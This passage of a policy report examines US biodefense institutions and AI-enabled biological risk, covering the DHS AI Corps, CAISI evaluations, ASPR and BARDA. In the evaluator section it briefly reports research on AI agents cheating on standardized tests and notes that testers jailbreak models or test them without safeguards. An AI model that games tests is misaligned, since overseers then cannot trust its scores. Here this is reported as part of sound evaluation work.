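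The jobs were mostly remote and at GS-15, the top grade of the main civil service pay scale. Federal News Network gave the salary range as $123,000 to $191,900 and noted that AI experts could earn far more in the private sector. If an AI laboratory offered a specialist a hypothetical $400,000 a year, even the best-paid DHS job would pay $208,100, or 52 percent, less. Laboratories can also offer shares, which the government can't match. Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer and chief AI officer, expected the mission to make up for the lower pay.

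DHS received more than 14,000 applications for the AI Corps, or about 280 for each job, many of them from people at large technology companies such as Meta and Google, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. This is good evidence that DHS could attract software engineers and product managers. It is weaker evidence that DHS could attract people who test frontier models for a living, since there are far fewer of them and the AI laboratories want them too.

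DHS announced its first 10 AI Corps hires in June 2024 (Axios, *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members*, 2024). It had hired 31 people by the end of October and 39 by December, and the rest were due to start soon after.

### What the corps built

The corps' best-known product was DHSChat, a chatbot that DHS launched in December 2024 for about 19,000 headquarters employees and some pilot users in ten of its agencies. Employees could already use commercial chatbots, but only with public information. DHSChat ran inside the department's own systems, so employees could use it to summarize internal documents or write code. It was one of 20 projects the corps led, according to HSToday's *DHS Launches DHSChat*.

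The corps also helped Homeland Security Investigations, a law enforcement agency within DHS, build a tool that summarizes investigative reports and finds key words across them. The tool was one of three trials of generative AI in 2024, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024). In another, FEMA used a language model to draft emergency plans for state and local governments. In the third, immigration officers practiced asylum interviews with a chatbot that played the applicant. Michael Boyce, the corps' director, said he wanted the chatbot to hallucinate a little, because real interviews go through interpreters and are full of confusion.

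None of this work was biodefense, though the FEMA trial came closest. DHS publicly described only some of the 20 projects, so one of the others may have been biological. The corps could hardly have contributed much to CWMD's report, which was finished two months before DHS announced the first hires.

### How the corps came apart

Hysen left in January 2025. David Larrimore, the chief technology officer who had helped create the corps, took over as chief AI officer with a team of about 150 employees and contractors. He left on April 25, in the same month that the press reported a DHS plan to cut the corps, according to Nextgov's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* (2025).

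In March 2026 FedScoop cited reports that the corps had disbanded and that its remaining members had moved to other jobs. DHS did not answer questions about it, so it is unclear when the corps disbanded. By then Chris Kraft, who had led the corps, was chief information officer of the Secret Service and was recruiting a similar team of 10 there.

The office that houses the AI Corps also kept changing leaders. Antoine McCord became chief information officer in March 2025 and left in August 2026, and Kyle Schutt replaced him, according to FedScoop's *Former DHS CIO lands back at Anduril*.

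Fast hiring may have made the corps easier to cut. DHS warned applicants that they might have to serve a year's probation, during which federal employees have less protection against dismissal. Anyone who began a year's probation in the autumn of 2024 was still serving it when the administration changed.

DHS continued to expand its use of AI. In January 2026 it listed more than 200 uses, nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement accounted for much of the growth, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. An AI company could therefore find that DHS is eager to buy its products but has no one to talk to about pathogens.

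### Three skills that often share one job title

"AI expert" can mean someone who deploys AI in an agency, someone who measures what a model can do, or, in biodefense, someone who can tell whether a model's answer is dangerous.

| Skill | A typical question | Where the government has it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying AI | Can this chatbot summarize case files without leaking them? | Information technology offices; formerly the AI Corps |
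| Evaluating a frontier model | Did the model fail because it lacks the ability, or because the tester asked badly? | CAISI |
| Judging biological danger | Would this advice work in a laboratory, and would it help an attacker? | NBACC, the CDC, the National Institutes of Health |

DHS hired the corps to deploy AI. In the vacancy notice, it asked for experience in delivering AI products, leading teams and winning over senior managers, but did not require any knowledge of biology. The notice mentioned dual use, meaning technology that can serve both good and harmful ends, only in a list of safety concerns about the department's own systems.

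An evaluator has a different problem, which is that test scores can mislead. A model may do badly on a biology test because its safeguards block the answers, so a low score is weak evidence of what someone could learn by getting around them. A model may also do well for the wrong reasons, such as cheating. CAISI has published research on how AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) try to cheat on standardized tests, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). Someone who has only installed chatbots might take either score at face value.

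Evaluating models well still requires a biologist. The models' errors in the 2025 novice trial, for example, could look sensible to a software engineer. A biologist can also tell when an alarming answer is standard textbook material.

Engineers who deploy AI could still help with biodefense, though not with evaluating frontier models. The corps would have been better suited to working on the software for BD21 and the data problems of the National Biosurveillance Integration Center than to red-teaming a chat model.

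### Where the government evaluates models

CAISI evaluates AI models for the whole government. The Commerce Secretary re-established the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, and by March 2026 it was testing models for dangerous capabilities in cyber, chemistry and biology.

CAISI's most valuable asset is probably its access to companies' models. Companies provide models before and after release and waive the terms of service that would otherwise forbid CAISI to jailbreak them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed testing agreements too. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* cites NIST's statement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can measure what the model knows instead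 of how well it refuses.

CAISI, the government's central AI evaluator, also relies on outside organizations for some of its biological expertise. NIST lists SecureBio and RAND among those that have agreements with CAISI to share private tests or data. CAISI has its own staff to judge what they send.

Outsiders learn little about the results of CAISI's tests, which it shares with developers in confidence. The published model reports that NIST cites in its presentation are about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and none cover biology. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the administration hasn't disclosed the details of the company agreements or what it would do if a model failed. CAISI's tests can inform a company or another agency, but they don't by themselves stop a release.

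### The TRAINS taskforce

Other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute founded on November 20, 2024, and CAISI now chairs. The founding members were the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, DHS and the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency within HHS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, each member will lend expertise, equipment and other resources, and will help develop tests, assess risks and red-team models.

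TRAINS is still operating. Its membership list included DHS and the National Institutes of Health in March 2026, and NIST said in May that more than 10 agencies were participating.

DHS's and HHS's contributions are harder to establish. NIST describes the members' duties in general terms and doesn't credit any test to either department. The only part of DHS it names is CISA, which specializes in cybersecurity. CISA's first chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, resigned in February 2025, three months after TRAINS began, and an effort to hire about five more people for her team stopped around the same time, according to Nextgov's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). DHS could have sent biologists from CWMD or NBACC instead, but NIST mentions neither.

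The National Institutes of Health is a sensible choice for judging whether a model's scientific advice is sound, but it mainly funds and conducts research and doesn't run the response to an attack. ASPR and the CDC, which would have more use for a warning, were not on the March list, though they may be among the agencies that have joined since.

### Borrowing specialists

An office that can't hire its own specialists can borrow them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and many nonprofits lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. Privately funded fellowships work similarly. The agency gets someone it could not have hired at GS-15 pay, sometimes at little cost. But if a charity pays the salary, it partly decides which subjects get a specialist, and critics may reasonably ask whose priorities the fellow serves.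 Fellows also tend to leave soon after learning how the agency works.

National laboratories are a steadier source of machine-learning staff. Their employees often have security clearances already, and the laboratories have long experience with classified research. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) is one of the ten that joined TRAINS. But the national laboratories belong to the Energy Department, so a DHS office that relies on them has to pay for the work and wait behind that department's own projects.

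Contractors can start quickly and bring products that already work, but an office with few technical staff will struggle to tell whether a product is worth the price. DHS's growing use of AI depends partly on such vendors, and three of the uses that Immigration and Customs Enforcement added by January 2026 are products from the data company Palantir. Close ties between officials and vendors add to the problem. McCord came to DHS from the defense company Anduril and has since returned there. While he was at DHS, the department's annual spending on Anduril rose from about $148 million to $431 million. The increase doesn't show that he influenced the contracts, but such ties give a department reason to want technical staff with no stake in the sale.

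Company briefings are the cheapest option, and CWMD relied on them heavily for its 2024 report. A developer knows its model better than anyone else, but it chooses what to present. An official who has never run an evaluation may not think to ask how many attempts the testers made, or whether they turned off the safeguards.

### Own specialists or a shared evaluator

One reason to rely on CAISI is that few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and spreading them over a dozen offices would leave most of those offices with one person and no equipment. Companies would also be right to resist giving a dozen agencies access to models without safeguards, because each additional user makes a leak more likely. An evaluator that has tested 40 models can also judge whether the next one is unusual.

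But CAISI is a shared evaluator with its own priorities, and it may not prioritize the questions of a biodefense office that depends entirely on it. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI, which covered spreading the use of AI, influencing other countries' adoption of it, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The presentation mentions biological testing separately, as part of CAISI's national security work. TRAINS also aims to send its findings to "key partners" in the national security community, and a public health office may not be one of them.

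Kraft gives a more practical argument for putting specialists inside each office. After running the central corps, he told FedScoop that it is easier to work from within an agency, "much closer to the mission", than to arrive as an outside group. He was promoting his new team at the time and talking about deploying AI. His point probably applies even more to biological risk, where the hard part is often deciding what to ask. A FEMA planner, for example, needs to know whether a new model changes which attacks a city should prepare for, and can't learn that from the model's score on a virology test.

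On balance, a partner office needs one or two people who can turn its concerns into tests and spot a weak result, but it doesn't need its own evaluation laboratory. At the top GS-15 salary of 2024, two such hires would cost $383,800 a year before benefits, a little over 1 percent of the $33.2 million that moved from CWMD to the Secretary's office for risk assessment and detection planning.

Persuading good candidates to come would be harder. They would have to take a large pay cut to join a department that let its last group of AI specialists scatter. The most qualified could do similar work at CAISI, with better access to the models.

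## The HHS preparedness agency, ASPR, and its record in emergencies

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) mostly prepares to respond when prevention fails, while CAISI and other evaluators try to find dangerous AI abilities before someone uses them. ASPR keeps the national stockpile of medicines and equipment, pays for new vaccines and drugs, and sends medical teams to disasters. Its record in emergencies is uneven, and its future has been uncertain since 2025.

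### An office created after two disasters

On September 11, 2001, some federal medical teams were ready to work but did not know where to go, and others waited at staging areas far from where they were needed, according to ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026). Hurricane Katrina exposed more weaknesses in 2005. Congress responded with the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response. The law also established BARDA and moved the medical teams from DHS back to HHS.

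| Task | What ASPR does | Whom it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic National Stockpile | Buys and stores medicines, vaccines and equipment | States, which hand them out |
| New countermeasures | Pays companies through BARDA | Manufacturers and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Hospital readiness | Gives grants to states and local health care coalitions | Hospitals, which pay most of their own costs |
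| Emergency response | Runs the National Disaster Medical System | Part-time medical staff and civilian hospitals |

The National Disaster Medical System can treat patients when local hospitals are full, move patients elsewhere and help identify the dead. The government set it up in the 1980s partly to care for large numbers of wounded soldiers, a duty that ASPR's *Ready When America Needs Us* (2026) describes as still "deeply important". If a biological attack came during a major war, soldiers and civilians could need the same hospital beds.

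ASPR can offer money, supplies and people, but it has little power to give orders. The HHS Secretary declares public health emergencies, and states run most of the response. ASPR also could not make an AI developer or a private laboratory change what it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity, and that only the select agent rules carry enforceable legal penalties.

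ASPR's most useful informal power may be its chairmanship of the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, a group of agencies that jointly decides which medical products the government needs. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* proposes that ASPR use this position to look regularly for defenses that work against any pathogen and are not drugs or vaccines. Better respirators and air cleaning would qualify. The proposal suits AI-enabled biological risk because a respirator can stop a virus nobody has seen before, which a stockpiled vaccine probably can't do.

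### What changed in 2022

Until July 2022, ASPR was a staff division within the HHS Secretary's office and relied on that office for much of its administration. Secretary Xavier Becerra then made it an operating division, giving it the same status as the CDC and the FDA. Its name also changed from the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response.

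The new status let ASPR build its own hiring and contracting offices. Its leader, Dawn O'Connell, told staff this would help them respond faster. HHS had needed more contracting capacity during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied heavily on the Pentagon's contracting officers. The change also put ASPR's leader on a more equal footing with the CDC director, whose cooperation ASPR needs in any outbreak.

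But Becerra could not give ASPR legal powers that only Congress can grant, and the change came with no new money. The CDC still collected the data on who was sick. ASPR could recruit for itself, but it still had to offer government pay, and GAO later advised it to strengthen its workforce planning. Because Becerra had raised ASPR's status without a new law, a later Secretary could try to lower it the same way.

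### Masks, vaccines and COVID-19

In 2019 ASPR ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic killing 586,000 Americans. Participants from HHS, other agencies and 12 states were confused about who was in charge, and they found that the country could not make enough protective equipment. The warning was accurate, but it came only months before a real pandemic, too late to fix much.

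In March 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 respirators, but HHS estimated that a severe year would require 3.5 billion. The stockpile had distributed about 85 million during the 2009 influenza pandemic, when the CDC still ran it, and neither the CDC nor ASPR had fully replaced them. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee (HELP), recalled in 2026 that many people who had protective equipment were using expired leftovers from 2009 (*Chairman Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Confirmation Hearing on Nominations for HHS, CDC*).

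Part of the problem was that Congress did not provide enough money to prepare for every threat, so the stockpile's managers had to choose among them. The *New York Times* found in 2021 that for most of the previous decade nearly half of the stockpile's budget had gone to anthrax vaccine. That was defensible after the anthrax letters of 2001, and it prepared the country well for another such attack, but it left the country badly prepared for a new virus. Managers of a stockpile for AI-enabled threats would face the same choice, with less certainty about which pathogen to expect.

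In March 2020 the White House made FEMA the lead coordinator of the COVID-19 response. People from outside ASPR also led Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of HHS and the Pentagon that began two months later. It aimed to develop vaccines quickly, mainly by paying companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown that the vaccines worked. The FDA authorized the first two vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

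ASPR deserves part of the credit for Operation Warp Speed, because BARDA, which is part of ASPR, supplied much of the money and knew the companies. But it isn't clear that ASPR could have run the program alone. The Pentagon handled much of the contracting and logistics, and the program had the President's backing and billions of dollars in emergency funds. ASPR took over the work at the end of 2021, after the hardest part was over.

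### The mpox vaccine that was in Denmark

Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, reached the United States in May 2022. This should have been an easier emergency because a vaccine already existed. The government had helped pay for its development as a defense against a smallpox attack.

Yet the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses in the country, enough for 1,200 people. It had let some 20 million older doses expire while officials waited for a freeze-dried version that would last longer. The government owned much more vaccine in Denmark, where the manufacturer is based, but part of it was in bulk and still had to be put into vials. The *New York Times* reported that August that HHS had been slow to order this work, and that by the time it did, the company had promised its filling line to other customers. Other doses were already in vials but had to wait until FDA staff inspected the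 plant. Nearly 800,000 doses became available at the end of July, shortly before cases peaked.

Delivery was also a problem. ASPR had inherited a stockpile that the CDC set up to send large shipments to a few places in each state, as an anthrax attack would require, but many clinics needed small ones. HHS eventually hired a commercial distributor to make the smaller deliveries.

ASPR had the right product but lacked filled vials, an inspected factory and a suitable delivery system. None of these failures involved science. AI may well speed up vaccine design, but it would have done little to reduce the delays of 2022.

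### Avian influenza and Ebola

When the H5N1 strain of avian influenza appeared in dairy cattle in March 2024, ASPR acted earlier than it had on mpox. It offered states protective equipment for farm workers and arranged for manufacturers to put almost 5 million doses of vaccine into vials before anyone knew whether the country would need them.

The next administration cancelled $766 million in contracts to develop mRNA vaccines against influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. HHS argued that the technology needed more testing. Former officials warned in KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* that the United States could be at the mercy of other countries in the next pandemic. Their warning is especially relevant to engineered pathogens, because a manufacturer can redesign an mRNA vaccine quickly once it has a virus's sequence.

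The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo has so far tested Washington's coordination more than ASPR's supplies. In June, News Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2026) reported that experts did not expect Ebola to cause a global epidemic but thought the administration had weakened disease surveillance, research and public trust. ASPR's main contribution at home is probably a network of hospitals with special isolation units, which it has funded since a Dallas hospital sent home a patient with Ebola in 2014 and two of its nurses later caught the disease. Those units can safely care for a few very sick people but would not help much with a virus that spreads as easily as influenza.

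### Why GAO put HHS on its High-Risk List

In January 2022, before the mpox outbreak, GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its High-Risk List, which names the parts of government most vulnerable to waste, mismanagement or failure. GAO said it had found the same kinds of problems in emergencies for more than a decade, including influenza, Zika, hurricanes and COVID-19. Its reasons were that HHS had not:

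- made clear who was responsible for what
- collected complete and consistent data
- communicated clearly with the public and its partners
- been open enough about its decisions and spending
- understood what its partners could and could not do

HHS had been slow to act on earlier advice. Of the 115 recommendations GAO had made on the subject since 2007, 72 (63 percent) were still open. HHS did not publicly dispute the listing. It replied that it shared GAO's urgency and wanted to make sure the country never faced such a pandemic again. Becerra's decision six months later to raise ASPR's status was a more concrete response, though it did more to address hiring and contracting than data or communication. HHS was still on the list when GAO updated it in February 2025.

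The first and last of GAO's reasons matter most to an outside partner. If an AI company found that its model could help someone make a pathogen resistant to a stockpiled drug, it would need to know whom to tell at HHS, and that person would need to know which hospitals and states could act. HHS has had trouble with both questions in emergencies involving familiar pathogens.

### A lapsed law and a plan to join the CDC

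Congress last renewed the preparedness act in 2019, and that renewal expired on September 30, 2023. ASPR did not face the same danger as CWMD, because the law that created the assistant secretary's post has no end date. Only spending authorizations and some smaller powers expired, such as a quick way to hire part-time staff for the medical teams. Congress has extended several of these powers in stopgap laws, but only for short periods, which makes planning harder. A full renewal was part of a large health package that collapsed in December 2024. In February 2026 a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026) still recommended that Congress reauthorize the act and retain ASPR, BARDA and the stockpile.

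The request to retain ASPR was a response to HHS's plan to move the agency, with about 1,000 employees, into the CDC. HHS announced the move on March 27, 2025, as part of a plan to cut 10,000 jobs across the department, and the cuts began within days, as Science News' *How U.S. public health cuts could raise risks of infectious diseases* reported.

There were reasons to merge ASPR into the CDC. The CDC ran the stockpile until 2018, and putting one agency in charge of epidemics might have reduced disputes over who does what. But much of ASPR's work has little to do with the CDC's, such as negotiating with manufacturers, preparing for hurricanes and chemical attacks, and moving patients and supplies. ASPR's leader would also have had to go through the CDC director to reach the Secretary, which would have undone most of the gain in standing from 2022.

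HHS does not seem to have carried out the move. In November 2026, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a list that the health policy organization KFF keeps up to date, showed ASPR directly under HHS and separate from the CDC. Sean Kaufman was running ASPR as principal deputy. The President had nominated him to lead it, and the Senate had held his hearing in July but had apparently not confirmed him.

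HHS fired dozens of people at ASPR and BARDA in 2025, according to Just Security, including some who trained state and local officials to use the stockpile's medicines and equipment. These jobs are easy to cut because their loss goes unnoticed until there is an emergency. The mpox rollout suggests that they matter then, because supplies don't help until someone local can receive and distribute them.

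ASPR's budget is large for civilian biodefense. Congress provided these amounts for its main programs in fiscal 2024, and the full-year continuing resolution kept funding near that level in 2025.

| Program | Fiscal 2024 (millions) |
|---|---|
| BARDA | $1,015 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 |
| Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures against deliberate threats | $825 |
| Hospital preparedness | $305 |

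The four budget lines add up to $3.1 billion, more than seven times CWMD's last full budget. About 90 percent of the money is for developing, buying and storing products. The companies that receive it have a reason to defend it in Congress, an advantage that CWMD lacked. Hospital preparedness funding has less political protection, and the administration proposed in its fiscal 2026 request to end the $240 million that goes to states and large cities for this work.

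### Who coordinates from the White House

An attack with an engineered pathogen would involve the FBI, the Pentagon, DHS and the State Department as well as HHS, and ASPR can't direct any of them. AHA's *Administration unveils biodefense strategy* reported in 2018 that HHS would lead President Trump's first National Biodefense Strategy. President Biden moved coordination to the White House in 2022.

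By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. That team shrank quickly in 2025, according to a *Washington Post* report by Ian Duncan, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). At times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. Those who covered the subject included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in biosecurity and an Air Force doctor.

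Duncan relied on anonymous former officials, and people who have lost influence may judge their successors harshly. But four agreed that the team had dwindled, and three gave the account of who replaced it. The White House did not answer his questions about staffing, but said that its commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and that Biden's screening policy, which NSTM-6 has since replaced, had been inadequate.

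Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law in December 2022 to coordinate federal agencies in a pandemic, so the President could not formally abolish it on his own. He could leave it without staff, however, and it was empty from the summer of 2025. Duncan dates its revival to the spring of 2026, as Ebola spread. By that summer it had one employee, Sara Brenner, a physician from the FDA who joined in July, according to The New Republic's *Trump's Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person*. Rachel Idowu, the new director of bioresponse on the National Security Council, shared the work. A former adviser to the office thought both women were very experienced but needed a full staff.

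Even this arrangement may not last. Al-Ahed News' *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner by Trump Administration* reported that Brenner would temporarily lead the FDA. The outlet is Lebanese and not a strong source on Washington appointments, and KFF still listed her as head of the pandemic office in November. If the report is right, the office has either lost its only known employee or must share her with a much larger agency.

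The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* takes a more charitable view of the reorganization. Every administration arranges this work differently, and a separate pandemic office had handled natural outbreaks while the National Security Council handled the rest of biodefense. Combining them makes sense because officials may not know for weeks whether an outbreak is natural. But the article criticizes the staff cuts and recommends hiring more people and putting the national security adviser in charge. In 2026 the adviser was Marco Rubio, who was also Secretary of State. He would have the rank to settle disputes between departments but probably not much time to do it, so the size of his staff would matter more.

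### The August 2026 initiative

In August 2026, Politico reported that the White House was starting an initiative on AI and biosecurity. The *Washington Post* added only that the initiative involved the White House cybersecurity office and a top HHS official, whom it did not name or connect to ASPR.

The cybersecurity office is an understandable choice because its staff already deal with the AI companies. They do so because the administration changed its mind about testing new models in the spring of 2026, after seeing their hacking abilities. But officials may wrongly treat biology as another form of hacking. A software company can often fix a security flaw in days, but a country that lacks a vaccine can't produce one that quickly. Someone from ASPR could explain how long it takes to develop, fill and deliver a countermeasure, and therefore how early the government would need a warning.

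Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. ASPR is well suited to act on such a trigger. For example, if tests showed that a model could help redesign a virus to escape an existing vaccine, ASPR could be required to review within 30 days whether the stockpile would still work. This would require only an agreement that the testers tell ASPR what they found, not the power to regulate AI companies.

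In July 2025, OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters to discuss using AI for biological defense. In 2026 it briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and it wants to give officials a version of its model for biodefense called Rosalind. Companies evidently don't need ASPR to reach government officials, but they may still need it to turn what they know into supplies and plans.

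### ASPR's own work on AI risk

ASPR's clearest contribution to reducing AI-enabled biological risk is its guidance on screening DNA orders, which it wrote mostly for reasons that predate current AI models. It does not appear to have tested AI models or published its own assessment of what malicious users could do with them.

Other offices have led newer policies. On July 20, 2026, the White House science office issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which ended federal support for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in specified ways. ASPR hosts the policy's web page. But the science office convenes the group that will monitor how AI affects biological research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

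HHS as a whole has been more interested in AI's medical uses than in its misuse. Two days after the research policy came out, the department joined the Genesis Mission, and the challenges it announced were on chronic disease, pediatric cancer and drug development, according to EIN Presswire's *HHS joins AI initiative on scientific research; OSTP releases AI report*. Drug development could help with biodefense, but none of the three challenges is about misuse.

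Joining the National Biodefense Science Board, which advises ASPR and the HHS Secretary, is one modest way to influence ASPR. In October 2026 HHS invited applications for the board's 13 seats, and people could nominate themselves until November 22. ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) describes the board as covering advances in biotechnology and genetic engineering but does not mention AI in that description, and no seat is reserved for a machine-learning specialist. Someone from a biotechnology company or university who understands biological AI models could fill one of the existing seats. The board can only give advice, but its members could publicly ask ASPR how it would learn about a dangerous model and what it would then do.

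## BARDA and the funding of AI-assisted vaccines, drugs and diagnostics

BARDA, ASPR's funding arm for medical countermeasures, could reduce AI-enabled biological risk mainly by funding treatments that would be ready if someone used AI to design or improve a pathogen. It has helped many products reach approval, but in 2025 HHS ordered it to wind down its work on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers can adapt fastest.

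### Why the market doesn't supply these products

A company that develops a smallpox drug has one likely customer, the government, and the drug may never be used. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drug costs $400 million to develop and that there is a 5 percent chance of an attack, after which governments would buy $4 billion worth of it. The company can expect 5 percent of $4 billion, or $200 million, which is half of what it would spend. If the drug would prevent $100 billion of harm in an attack, its expected value to everyone else is $5 billion. So a sensible company would turn down a project worth far more to the public than it costs. The company also couldn't be sure of the $4 billion, because a government in an emergency may insist on a low price.

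Congress first tried to solve this with the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years and let HHS sign contracts to buy products that were still years from approval. That November, HHS agreed to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen would receive very little until it delivered. It had trouble keeping the vaccine stable and missed a deadline for starting a trial, and HHS cancelled the contract in December 2006.

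Congress created BARDA that same month, partly to help companies survive the years before they deliver a product. BARDA specializes in advanced development, the stage after basic research that includes large trials and setting up a factory, and it now has several ways to pay for this work.

| Method | When the money arrives | Who pays for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced-development contract | As the work proceeds, often in stages that BARDA can choose to extend | Mostly BARDA |
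| Milestone payment | When the company completes an agreed step, such as a trial | Both |
| Project BioShield purchase | Mostly on delivery, with up to half available earlier for milestones | Mostly the company, until delivery |
| Other transaction | On terms that the two sides negotiate | Depends on the terms |
| Prize | When judges accept a result or, in an early round, a plan | Mostly the contestants |

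An "other transaction" is an agreement that falls outside most federal procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate terms such as patents and cost sharing. This suits an AI company that has never worked for the government and lacks the accounting system an ordinary contract requires. BARDA has also invested in companies through an outside partner, the Global Health Investment Corporation.

Prizes let BARDA back unusual ideas cheaply because it doesn't pay for most of the failures. But a small company may run out of cash before it wins a prize. A promise to buy works better for a product that, unlike VaxGen's, is nearly finished.

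### Budget and approved products

BARDA's regular budget more than doubled in the decade to 2024, before adjusting for inflation. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and exclude emergency money, which was many times larger than the regular budget during the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Fiscal year | BARDA | Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $415 | $255 |
| 2016 | $512 | $510 |
| 2018 | $537 | $710 |
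| 2020 | $562 | $735 |
| 2022 | $745 | $780 |
| 2024 | $1,015 | $825 |

After the continuing resolution of 2025, HHS received a regular appropriation for fiscal 2026, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* uses as its baseline for 2027. The President's 2027 request would cut ASPR by $356 million but spare its work on countermeasures (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut ASPR by $44 million overall but give Project BioShield more money (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC*). Both parties have supported this spending for twenty years, so BARDA's budget is probably safer than any DHS biodefense office's.

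BARDA says it had supported roughly 100 products and uses that the FDA approved, licensed or cleared by 2025. They include the smallpox drug tecovirimat, the vaccine that doctors later used against mpox, and a vaccine and two antibody treatments for Ebola. Few drug companies could match that number, but it includes tests and devices as well as drugs, and BARDA shares the credit with the companies involved and other agencies.

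Approval also doesn't guarantee that a product works in sick people. Researchers can't ethically infect volunteers with smallpox, so the FDA approved tecovirimat in 2018 based on studies of its effectiveness in animals and its safety in humans. When researchers later tested it in people with mpox, a related disease, it didn't make their lesions heal faster. It might still work against smallpox, but the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that a stockpiled drug will work.

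The Ebola products are also limited to a single species of the virus. The 2026 outbreak involved a different species, Bundibugyo, which has no licensed vaccine. If BARDA's products can fail against a natural relative of a known virus, they could also fail against a deliberately altered one, which is the best argument for drugs that work against many viruses at once.

### The 2026 antiviral prize

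On February 3, 2026, BARDA opened the Small Molecule Approaches for Rapid and Robust Treatment (SMART) Antiviral Prize. ASPR's *BARDA Launches $100 Million Prize Competition to Spur Innovation* (2026) describes it as a contest for drugs that each work against several related viruses. The contest covers the virus families Flaviviridae, which includes dengue, Zika and West Nile viruses, and Togaviridae, which includes chikungunya virus. The FDA has not approved a broad-spectrum antiviral for either family.

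The competition's four stages follow the usual steps of drug development. A "hit" is a compound that shows some activity against a virus, and a "lead" is an improved version worth developing further.

| Stage | What a team has to produce | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A convincing plan | Nine awards of $2.5 million |
| 1. Hit-to-lead | Related compounds that reliably act against the viruses in cells, with early safety data | Up to seven awards of $7.5 million |
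| 2. Lead optimization | A drug candidate that works in animals | Not yet announced |
| 3. Readiness for human trials | The safety and manufacturing data that the FDA requires before a first trial in people | Not yet announced |

BARDA originally planned eight concept awards and six awards of $6 million in Stage 1, according to Apadula's *The SMART Antiviral Prize*. When ASPR (2026) announced the first winners on August 26, it also added $50 million, bringing the total to $150 million. The first two stages account for up to $75 million, leaving at least $75 million for the later stages, which involve animal studies and manufacturing and usually cost more per drug.

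Six of the nine winners are working on Flaviviridae: Emory University, Hackensack Meridian Health, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, Rockefeller University, and the companies Neomorph and Shionogi. RTI International, Stanford University and Washington University in St. Louis are working on Togaviridae.

Michael Diamond and his colleagues at WashU are looking for a broad-spectrum drug that blocks the enzyme that alphaviruses (a group within Togaviridae) use to copy their genetic material. WashU's *Prize supports hunt for broad-spectrum antivirals* (2026) explains that this enzyme varies little from one alphavirus to the next, so one compound might stop many of them. It probably varies little because most changes to it would harm the virus. Someone who redesigned an alphavirus to escape a vaccine would therefore still struggle to make it escape the drug.

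Such a drug would protect only against the virus family it was made for. An alphavirus drug would probably do nothing against influenza or a coronavirus. Mosquitoes spread most of the viruses in the competition, so these viruses are unlikely to cause a fast global pandemic. The equine encephalitis viruses are the most relevant to biodefense. They are alphaviruses that can cause lasting brain damage, and the United States and the Soviet Union both studied one of them as a weapon during the Cold War.

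### AI in the awards and in the publicity

AI featured more in the prize's announcements than in its rules. Start2 Group (2025), which runs the competition for BARDA, presented it as a chance to apply new approaches "including AI-enabled drug discovery and design". ASPR's launch announcement mentioned AI once, in a list of fields whose experts the competition would bring together. Neither ASPR's announcement of the winners nor WashU's description of its own project mentioned AI.

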